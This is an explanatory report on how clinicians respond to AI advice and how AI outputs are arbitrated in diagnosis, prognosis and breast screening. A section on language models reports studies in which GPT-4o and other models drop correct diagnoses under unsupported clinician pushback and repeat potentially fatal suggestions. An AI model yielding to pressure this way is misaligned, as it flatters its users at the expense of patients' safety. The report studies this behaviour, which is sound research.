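Most experiments with wrong advice concern diagnosis. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave cases of acute respiratory failure to 457 clinicians in 13 American states. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased model, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided baseline. In the group's later experiment, with 259 clinicians, accuracy fell by about the same amount.

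Jabbour and colleagues also showed clinicians which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used, but this did little to recover the loss. Such explanations seem to add little even when the model is mostly right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with an explanation as well, but the gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. A highlighted area shows which part of an image influenced the output, but a clinician still has to judge whether the output is correct.

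Training in AI does not remove the problem either. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

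Bihorac describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that got worse during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal, and cited a muscle test that was not in the case.

Physicians given accurate suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some suggestions with planted errors scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had accurate suggestions. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the other three, the gap in reasoning scores in those cases was about 23 points. As Bihorac points out, everyone had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much the course helped.

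Experience may protect some clinicians from being misled by wrong AI advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a 2025 study, primary care physicians and medical students judged photographs of eardrums with advice from an invented AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy overall but did not mislead the most experienced physicians, who still gained from AI support.

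### Learning from outcomes

A clinician might also discover from patients' outcomes that a model is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments, with 105 physicians in the first and 118 in the second. Each physician decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physician immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

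The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who didn't, whatever their label. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct answer was 50 for both, the difference between the two recovery rates.

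Acting on the false label produced outcomes that seemed to confirm it. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, only because fewer of the others received the drug. This resembles the self-fulfilling prophecy in intensive care.

But that can't be the whole explanation, because the difference between the groups persisted in a second experiment that removed this cause. In that experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the drug was useless and both groups did equally well. Physicians still treated 78% of the first group and 37% of the second. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, though the correct rating was 0 for both.

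The physicians knew nothing about the disease beyond what they saw in the experiment, and nobody had told them whether the AI was validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification may be reasonable in that position. The final ratings are harder to justify, because by then each physician had seen 60 outcomes. An intensive care physician has far more medical knowledge, but gets slower feedback and never learns what would have happened if stopped treatments had continued.

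Evidence from real consultations is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that supports consultations when patients move from primary to specialist care. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from the notes of those who did not, and their diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The physicians do not seem to have simply copied the chatbot, but the comparison did not test what they would have done with seriously wrong advice.

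### When clinicians reject correct advice

Researchers have given less attention to clinicians wrongly dismissing a model's advice, and direct experiments on prognosis are hard to find. The low weights in the palliative care trial are perhaps the nearest evidence. For diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave complex written cases to 50 physicians. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this, and the physicians may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions.

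Another study gives a clearer sign that people dismiss AI advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. For the first ten recordings, the AI was right 90% of the time, but participants were right only 81% after seeing its advice. They must therefore have rejected correct advice in at least 9% of their judgements, or in 19% if they caught all of the AI's errors.

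Sometimes dismissal seems to come down to one person's habits. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026), cardiologists used AI to look for a severely narrowed heart valve on ultrasound. One reader had low accuracy alone and did no better with the AI, while the AUROC of the other four rose from 0.866 to 0.894. The researchers separated out this reader after seeing the results, so this is weak evidence about cardiologists in general. It does show how a modest average benefit can conceal someone who hardly responds to the AI at all. (Radiologists reading mammograms have also overruled correct AI flags.)

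### When the model changes its answer

Bamodu and colleagues' cardiac arrest model gives the same probability for the same 18 predictors, whatever the physician thinks, but a physician's opinion can become part of a language model's input.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, March 2026) tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each version analysed every case 20 times from the description alone. It then did the same after receiving a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and being told to make its own analysis. One list came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis, while the other imitated an inexperienced clinician who had missed it.

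After receiving the expert's list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. Some of that gain must come from copying, since the list contained the correct diagnosis. After receiving the misleading list, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, though the models varied widely. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and zero for one version of Gemini 3 Pro. The misleading lists also contained harmful next steps, which clinicians had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal ones at least once.

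In another test, a simulated clinician argued with the model after it had chosen a diagnosis. When the model was wrong, the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis. When it was right, the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The table gives the share of runs in which selected models switched to the clinician's diagnosis:

| Model | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
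|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-80B, without extended reasoning | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3-80B, with extended reasoning | 12% | 7% |

The models showed much the same trade-off as the clinicians. Those that readily accepted good corrections tended to accept bad ones too. More reasoning before each answer made GPT-5 less likely to change its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

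In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (August 2026), Zhu, Pan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 on 308 multiple-choice questions about common clinical situations, varying who disagreed with the model and how. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the other opinion in 3.5% of disagreements with a medical student and 14.4% of those with a specialist in the field. A claim that the physician had been right, and the model wrong, in all nine previous cases raised the rate from 4.1% to 16.6%, although the model had no access to those cases.

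Physicians' arguments influenced GPT-4o's answers much more than their claims of seniority did. When a physician asserted a wrong answer without giving a reason, GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer in 1.2% of trials. This rose to 31.2% when the physician added a plausible but fabricated argument, and to 38.7% when the physician also claimed seniority. A sound argument led GPT-4o to correct 93.5% of its wrong answers. GPT-4o had written the fabricated arguments itself, so they may have worked unusually well on it.

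GPT-4o also changed correct answers more often when more people disagreed. It changed 1.4% of its correct answers when one physician named a wrong answer, 22.0% when three physicians did, and 24.1% when a hospital review committee did, although none of them gave a reason. The effect almost disappeared when the message added that current guidelines supported the model's original answer, a claim the model could not check. Repeating a bare objection for ten turns led GPT-4o to change a correct answer at some point in 22.7% of cases, though it often changed back.

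A disagreement can therefore disappear without anyone resolving it. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with independent errors, the clinician and the model disagreed about 290. The model was right about 170 of these patients and the clinician about the other 120. Suppose the clinician argues with the model before anyone calls a reviewer, and the model drops 30% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones, roughly as GPT-4o did.

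The model then changes 51 correct answers and 108 wrong ones when the clinician challenges them, which leaves the reviewer with 131 cases. If the reviewer is still right 80% of the time, about 107 patients end up with a wrong answer, compared with 88 when the clinician doesn't challenge the model. The hospital would record less than half as many disagreements. In 51 cases, the clinician would believe that the AI had confirmed a diagnosis it originally contradicted.

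Neither study tested prognosis, and newer models may respond differently. But the problem could be harder to notice with prognosis, because a probability can shift by degrees. If a language model raised its estimate from 15% to 30% after a physician objected, the change might look like a reasonable refinement, even if the physician had offered no new evidence.

### Should the clinician answer first?

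One proposed safeguard is for clinicians to record their own estimate before they see the model's. Bihorac cites a 2026 review by Brode in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that recommends this. Schlicker and colleagues tested it in their study of heart sounds. Half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answer, while the other half saw the advice first. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first block of ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0% in the next three.

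Recording an answer first made no difference to accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who had recorded an answer first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the advice first. The unaided answers of those who answered first had not got worse, but their confidence in those answers had fallen faster than their trust in the AI, and some had apparently begun to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. The sample was small, and an AI that is always wrong is an extreme case, but the result does not support the idea that recording an answer first is enough protection against wrong advice.

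In Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 70 American physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. They scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% without AI. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, but the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* suggests that a second opinion may not influence experts who have already formed a judgement, which could explain this gap.

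Answering before they see the AI's opinion has not made clinicians more accurate, and it may make them slower to accept good advice. The better argument for it is that a hospital can't otherwise tell what the AI changed. Because the physicians in one group had recorded their first answers, Everett and colleagues could see that scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the AI's opinion and fell in 12. A hospital would need similar records to find out whether its own staff trust the AI too much or too little. It would also need those records to apply the rule of disagreement, which depends on the physician having a separate view.

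### Keeping the clinician's view from the model

The case for running the model without the clinician's opinion is stronger. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases, and in half of them the AI had received the physician's answers. The AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of those cases, compared with 3% of the others. This happened even though the AI had been instructed to disregard the physician's input, so such an instruction works much less well than withholding the input.

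This shows that withholding the clinician's view makes the model's opinion more independent, but not that patients do better. Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" order for models that readily agree with clinicians. A hospital could satisfy this recommendation and Brode's by having the physician and the model answer separately and then revealing both answers. Bihorac proposes that hospitals ask vendors to demonstrate this. Separate answers may be harder to get from a language model that reads the whole medical record, because the record may already contain the physician's view. If yesterday's note reads "poor outlook, discuss with family", someone would have to remove it or give the model only measurements and test results.

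When the model has to see the clinician's reasoning, Lopez and colleagues found two measures that helped. The first was to add a statement that the clinician was not confident. In the three models they tested, this recovered the correct diagnoses that the models had missed after seeing misleading lists, and the models still benefited from expert lists. But it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. The second was to run each case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping 73.1% of the helpful ones.

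### Keeping both answers from the second reviewer

A colleague who gives a second opinion could also assess the case before seeing the clinician's or the model's answer. Nobody seems to have tested this with human reviewers. Sanchez and colleagues, for example, proposed a neutral question for second readers but used it only in a simulation.

The reasoning for an independent second opinion is still good. The palliative care trial showed that clinicians move towards an estimate they have seen, whether they think it came from an algorithm or a colleague. A neurologist who first hears "the model's estimate is 15% and mine is 50%" is likely to settle somewhere in between, and the physician may then mistake this for independent support for a compromise. The neurologist could, with little extra effort, read the notes, examine the patient and write down an estimate before hearing the other two. They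 could then discuss their reasons as usual. The notes may reveal the physician's opinion to the neurologist, as they may to the model, so the neurologist should perhaps start with the examination and the test results.

### Showing how often the model is wrong

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) also tested whether information about a model's accuracy helps. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and the suggestions for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each suggestion. Each accuracy rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families.

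Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most encouraging result for any safeguard aimed at clinicians, although the interval is wide. Qazi and colleagues tested the general accuracy figure and the ratings for each suggestion only together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

The ratings for each suggestion probably did more than a general accuracy figure. A general figure doesn't help a physician tell good outputs from bad ones, and it can become out of date. Schlicker and colleagues told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, and they suspect that this figure encouraged people to keep trusting it as it failed. Ratings from other AI models have a weakness too, because several models can agree on a wrong answer. A hospital might also have to consider how jurors would react to a displayed error rate.

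For a prognosis, the physician could not decide what to do with an estimate of 15% from a single error rate. It would be more useful to show how many earlier patients at the same hospital with estimates close to 15% recovered, and how many of the others died after staff withdrew treatment. The trial did not test such a display.

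## What has breast screening shown about settling disagreements by arbitration?

Breast screening programmes routinely send disagreements between two readers to a third reader or a panel, and several have done so with AI as one of the two readers. They also find out fairly soon which of the women they call back have cancer. Screening therefore provides the best available evidence on what human reviewers do with a disputed AI output, although it covers only diagnosis from images.

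### How double reading and arbitration work

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe the steps in the German programme:

1. A radiographer takes four X-ray images (a mammogram), two of each breast.
2. Two radiologists read the images independently.
3. If both consider them normal, the woman needs no further tests until the next screening round.
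4. If at least one of them sees something suspicious, both discuss the images with a head radiologist in a consensus conference.
5. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman, which means inviting her back for further tests. These may include ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging and a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for examination.

In Britain, the NHS's *Breast screening* guidance on image reading also makes double reading mandatory, but local services arbitrate differently. According to the older NHS document *Arbitration guidance*, some let a third reader decide alone and others convene a small panel. Some arbitrate only when the two readers disagree, while others also review recalls on which both agree. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied five British services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.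 In four of them, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, so the two readings were not always independent.

A second reader finds cancers that the first missed but also raises more false alarms. Arbitration is meant to remove the false alarms without losing the cancers, and it seems to work. Diagnostic Imaging's *Double reading arbitration improves cancer detection mammograms* describes an analysis of 805,206 British women in which double reading with arbitration led to fewer recalls and found more cancers than a single reader would have.

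Arbitrators still make many mistakes. In the Danish study *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, arbitrators working without AI recognised 91.2% of the cancers among the scans that reached them, but cleared only 52.5% of the healthy women. This implies that they were right about roughly 55% of the scans, well below the 80% assumed for the reviewer in the earlier examples. But missing a cancer is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test, so it makes sense for arbitrators to recall many women who are probably healthy, even though this makes them wrong more often.

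The positive predictive value is the share of flagged or recalled women who turn out to have cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines an interval cancer as one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These are cancers that the readers and arbitrators may have missed.

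AI can enter this process at several points. It can replace the second reader, so that its disagreements with the first reader go to arbitration. It can act as a third reader, with reviewers checking the scans it flags even when both radiologists consider them normal. Or it can run in the background until a radiologist has called a scan normal, and then show a prompt if it rates the scan as highly suspicious. The prompt differs from Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement because the same radiologist is expected to look again before anyone consults a colleague.

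### A prompt after a normal reading

Eisemann and colleagues studied such a prompt in PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged scans it classified as clearly unsuspicious as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. If a radiologist read one of the scans it classified as most suspicious and saw nothing wrong, the software then displayed an alert and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion.

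For each of the 260,739 women in the AI group, at least one of the two radiologists used this software. Radiologists saw the prompt for 2,233 scans and accepted it for 1,077, or 48%. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 9.1% of the prompts and 37.7% of the resulting recalls ended in a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have flagged some of them.

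Radiologists also disagreed with the AI in the opposite direction, sending 8,032 scans that it had tagged as normal to a consensus conference. This led to 1,905 recalls and to 20 cancers being detected, in 0.25% of the scans. That is one cancer for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every 2.7 recalls resulting from the prompts.

The two groups of scans were too different for this comparison to show that the AI was 36 times better at spotting cancer. The prompts came from the 1.5% of scans that the AI rated most suspicious, while the "normal" tags covered the 59.4% that it rated least suspicious. The second group contained so few cancers that even an excellent radiologist would find few there. The comparison also omits the other 1,455 cancers in the AI group, which radiologists found without accepting a prompt, on scans that the AI had not tagged as normal. The "normal" tag was also visible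 in the worklist, so it may have led some radiologists to ignore a finding they would otherwise have pursued.

The figures do support the narrower conclusion that radiologists' objections to the "normal" tag led to many recalls for each cancer they found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read those scans. Recalls would have been 15.0% lower than without AI, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher, but 20 women with cancer whose scans the AI had tagged as normal would not have been diagnosed.

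Overall, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with about the same recall rate. The researchers had to adjust these figures heavily because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the difficult ones. After the adjustment, a check with a dummy intervention showed almost no remaining bias.

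PRAIM can't yet show whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 prompts. Those prompts didn't lead to biopsies, so any cancers in the women concerned will mostly be found over the following two or three years.

### Whose flag does the panel believe?

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 54,991 women. Any scan that one of the three flagged went to a consensus discussion. In 2025, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, reported what happened to the 5,489 flagged scans, according to who had flagged them:

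| Flagged by | Scans discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 |

The panel recalled women three times as often when only one radiologist had flagged the scan as when only the AI had. But among the women recalled, those flagged only by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those flagged only by one radiologist.

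Part of that second gap comes from how the panel chose which women to recall. If it acted only on the AI's most alarming flags but recalled women more readily when a colleague had flagged them, cancer would be more common among the AI's recalls even if the two sets of flags were equally good. Counting cancers per flag rather than per recall avoids this problem. The panel found cancer in 1.0% of the scans that only the AI had flagged and 0.5% of those that only one radiologist had flagged. Both are minimum figures, and the AI's is probably less complete because the panel sent home 1,800 of the 1,886 women only the AI had flagged without further tests.

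When both radiologists were suspicious and the AI was not, the panel recalled most of the women and found cancer in nine of 629. When the AI and only one radiologist were suspicious, the panel recalled fewer women but found cancer in 61 of 632. A second radiologist's agreement was therefore much weaker evidence of cancer than the AI's. Correlated errors are a likely reason, since two radiologists with similar training may both find the same harmless shadow suspicious.

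Dembrower and colleagues suspect that radiologists rely on a flag differently depending on whether it comes from software or a colleague. But according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they also acknowledge that the signs on scans flagged only by the AI may be harder for a radiologist to see. So a panel that finds nothing in the marked area isn't necessarily biased against the AI. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing panels the same flags with the source hidden or switched, much as Bruun and colleagues did with advice on survival.

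### Correct recalls that arbitrators overruled

The abstract can't show whether the Swedish panel was wrong about the women it sent home. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) could check such decisions in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* because they used old mammograms, mostly from 2016, and 39 months of follow-up had already shown which women developed cancer.

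The researchers selected 50,000 women from two London screening centres and analysed 45,602. They excluded the rest mainly because the AI could not process scans with implants or an unusual number of images. They compared two versions of the process for each woman. One used the decisions of the original two readers, and the other replaced the second reader with Google's AI. Whenever the centre's rules called for arbitration, a pair drawn from 22 experienced readers decided the case together, which happened 8,732 times. The pair looked at the current mammogram, any earlier one, the first reader's notes, and either the second reader's notes or the areas marked by the AI.

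After arbitration, the version with AI detected 49.2% of cancers and the version with two human readers 48.0%. They correctly cleared 96.8% and 96.5% of the healthy women. The AI version met the study's standard of non-inferiority, which allowed it to be at most five percentage points worse. (Detection looks poor in both because the researchers also counted interval cancers and those found at the next round three years later, many of which were barely visible or invisible in 2016.)

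The AI had seemed most promising on those later cancers. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers and 34.0% of the next-round cancers, more than twice the share flagged by two human readers. Arbitration removed most of this chance to find cancers earlier, leaving only 8.8% and 8.1% flagged, compared with 5.9% and 5.5% for the human readers.

Arbitrators correctly overruled 2,307 (73.8%) of the AI's 3,124 false alarms that went to arbitration. They also overruled 93 correct recalls. Of these women, 28 later had an interval cancer and 52 had cancer found at the next screening round. The original screening had caught the cancer in the other 13.

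Many of these 93 dismissals were reasonable. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the women. In 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had good reason to reject what it showed them. In 24, it had marked only the cancer, and in another 20 it had marked both the cancer and healthy areas. The remaining four had more than one cancer, and the AI had found only one. About three quarters of the 93 women also had an earlier mammogram, which the AI did not use. An arbitrator who saw the same shadow on both scans might reasonably have concluded that it was harmless.

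Following the AI every time would also have led to many more unnecessary recalls. Cancer was present or developed in about 4% of the women whose AI recall the arbitrators overruled, compared with 20% of the women recalled in the AI version. Recalling the overruled women too would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how a programme weighs one earlier diagnosis against about 25 unnecessary recalls. For nearly half of the cancers in the overruled group, further tests might also have focused on the wrong place.

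A calculation without real arbitrators would not have shown this. Kelly and colleagues estimated that replacing the second reader with the same AI would raise cancer detection by about 18% to 20%, based on what the readers and the AI flagged before arbitration. When real people arbitrated, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 7.6 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The studies covered different numbers of services, but this hardly explains so large a gap.

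AI also moved some of the work from reading to arbitration. Human readings fell by 46%, after allowing for scans the AI could not process. Arbitrations rose by 22% at the centre that already reviewed every recall and by 142% at the one that reviewed only disagreements. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time would still fall by 44% at the first centre and 36% at the second.

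### When the AI's extra flags found nothing

A British evaluation published in 2025 had a much less favourable result. AuntMinnieEurope's *Study AI still not ready for routine use in mammography* reports that Puri, Bagnall and Erdelyi ran an AI silently as a third reader for 9,547 women in Derby and Burton. The AI flagged 13.6% of them for recall, while the human readers recalled 3.2% after discussion. A group of readers reviewed the 1,135 scans that only the AI had flagged and recalled one woman, who did not have cancer. The AI also missed eight of the 91 cancers that the radiologists found, including seven that both radiologists had flagged. Puri and colleagues concluded that the software was not safe to use in practice.

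The eight missed cancers are solid evidence against replacing a human reader with this AI. The 1,135 flags are harder to interpret, because the reviewers sent all but one of those women home without further tests. Human readers had already found nearly all the cancers the evaluation could count, so the AI had little chance to outperform them. Longer follow-up is needed to show whether the flags were worthless or the reviewers dismissed some early cancers.

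Other programmes that reviewed the AI's extra flags did find cancers. In Aberdeen, reviewers looked again at 1,345 scans that only the AI had flagged for recall (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. For four of these 11, arbitrators had already discussed the scan and decided against recall before they knew the AI's result. In Germany, the AI's flags went to the ordinary consensus conference (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). This added 861 scans to the conference and led to 149 more recalls and 10 more cancers found.

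| Source | Share of all scans flagged by AI | Extra flags reviewed | Women recalled | Cancers | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisemann and colleagues | 1.5% | 2,233 | 541 | 204 | 91 |
| Dembrower and colleagues | 5.5% | 1,886 | 86 | 19 | 10 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 8.0% | 861 | 149 | 10 | 12 |
| de Vries and colleagues | 14.6% | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 8 |
| Derby and Burton, from AuntMinnieEurope | 13.6% | 1,135 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

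PRAIM stands out because its software showed prompts only for the most suspicious scans. Three of the other programmes found roughly 10 cancers per 1,000 extra flags. Derby and Burton found none, but would have found about nine at the Aberdeen rate, so bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The women don't seem to have been very different, since human readers found almost the same number of cancers per 1,000 women in both places. The remaining possible explanations are the software and the reviewers. The Aberdeen reviewers didn't spend especially long on the scans, taking 30 seconds or less on 63% of them, but they recalled 4.1% of the women, compared with 0.1% in Derby and Burton.

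The number of disagreements also depends on the software's threshold for flagging a scan. When Kelly and colleagues installed Google's AI at two London services in late 2023, they used a threshold based on scans from 2016. The AI flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of scans, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers, and the researchers had to raise the threshold after about two weeks. Newer X-ray machines probably contributed to the high rates. In Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader*, the Derby researchers warn that so many flags would greatly increase arbitration and could lead to unnecessary recalls, particularly if less experienced readers lead the arbitration.

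Humans and AI also miss different cancers. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, the nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a type that usually grows slowly. The 13 that it missed included four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type. A programme that replaced a radiologist with this AI might find about as many cancers as before, but more slow-growing ones and fewer aggressive ones. The four missed triple-negative cancers are a reason for caution, but they are too few to establish a pattern.

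### What carries over to prognosis

A biopsy can settle whether a recalled woman has cancer, no matter who raised the suspicion. A cancer that arbitrators wrongly dismiss is often found later, which is how Warren and colleagues identified most of the 93 overruled recalls. No test like a biopsy can settle a disputed prognosis, and whenever staff withdraw treatment, the prophecy becomes self-fulfilling, so the outcome cannot be used to check it.

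A biopsy can confirm a cancer, but it cannot show whether finding it helped the woman. In PRAIM, much of the increase in detection came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never cause harm, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. A better test is whether fewer women later have interval cancers. In the Swedish randomised trial MASAI, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer*. Even with 105,934 participants, the result is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. MASAI used AI to choose between single and double reading and to support the radiologists, so it did not test arbitration on its own.

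Screening programmes can also learn from large numbers of similar cases, which an intensive care unit can't. Even so, ScreenTrustCAD included almost 55,000 women and found only 28 cancers that a single reader had flagged. Suppose a hospital treats 60 comatose patients a year after cardiac arrest, and the model and the physicians disagree about a quarter of them. After ten years it would have 150 disagreements, and by then both the model and the treatments would have changed. Hospitals would have to pool their records to find out whether the model's or the physicians' prognosis deserves more weight.

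Time is less of an obstacle, except in emergencies. Human readers at the London services typically looked at a scan two days after it was taken, and a few more days for arbitration would rarely matter. There is also time to review the case of the man in the coma.

Some of the lessons about reviewers probably do apply. The London arbitrators did their job reasonably well and still removed most of the AI's advantage on later cancers, so a hospital should not assume that a second opinion will preserve what a good model adds. A prognosis may be even easier to dismiss. An arbitrator can look at the area an AI has marked on a mammogram and judge whether it is suspicious, but the neurologist has nothing to look at except "15%". To judge that number, the neurologist would need to see which inputs the model used and which of the later tests it never received.

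In German breast screening, a single suspicious reading is enough for a consensus conference, because missing a cancer is worse than holding an unnecessary meeting. After a cardiac arrest, the worst mistake is to withdraw treatment from someone who would have made a recovery they valued. The equivalent rule would be to hold a review before withdrawing treatment whenever either the physician's or the model's prognosis includes a realistic chance of such a recovery.

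## How do team meetings use a model's prediction?

A breast screening panel usually answers one question from one set of images. A team discussing a patient who has not woken up has to combine many examination results, some of which conflict, and a model's output may be only one of them.

Such a meeting takes place every week at the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris, where intensive care physicians, neurologists, radiologists, specialists in brain recordings and neuroscientists assess patients with severe brain injuries. *Multimodal assessment improves neuroprognosis performance in clinically unresponsive critical-care patients* (Rohaut, Calligaris and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team works and what happened to the patients it assessed between 2009 and 2021.

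### A week of tests in Paris

Other intensive care units referred 96% of the patients for an expert assessment, typically about a month after the injury. Few patients were still in a coma. Most were either in a vegetative state, in which the eyes may open but there is no sign of awareness, or minimally conscious, with slight but definite signs of awareness. The man in the invented case would be an unusually early referral, only three days after his cardiac arrest.

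The assessment usually takes a week. Because awareness can come and go, staff examine the patient repeatedly and score the responses on a 23-point scale. If a nurse, a physiotherapist or a relative notices a new behaviour, a clinician scores the patient again. The team also records an EEG with 256 electrodes while playing sequences of sounds, to see whether the brain registers an unexpected sound. Scans show the brain's structure and, in some patients, its activity.

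Two of the inputs come from software that relies on data from earlier patients. One program classifies the patient's level of consciousness from the EEG. The other predicts recovery by measuring the condition of the brain's white matter on a scan and comparing it with scans of patients whose outcomes are known. The team added both in 2015, as the number of markers it used grew from four to 12.

At the meeting, the team first reviews the patient's history, the cause of the injury and all the results. It then considers how well the results point to a single outcome, with no formula for weighing them. For example, the white-matter measurement counts for more when a lack of oxygen caused the injury. The team gives a result less weight if the cause of the injury is unusual, the recording is poor, or the patient has a deficit that could hide awareness. It also distrusts combinations that should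 not occur, such as a response to a complex pattern of sounds in a brain that does not respond to a simple one.

Suppose the EEG software classifies a patient as minimally conscious, but the patient never responds to spoken commands. If the team suspects deafness, the lack of response is only weak evidence that the patient is unconscious, so it largely stops conflicting with the software's result. If the patient moved during the EEG, the software's result is the weaker evidence, and the team tries to repeat the recording. If neither explanation applies, the team calls the prognosis uncertain.

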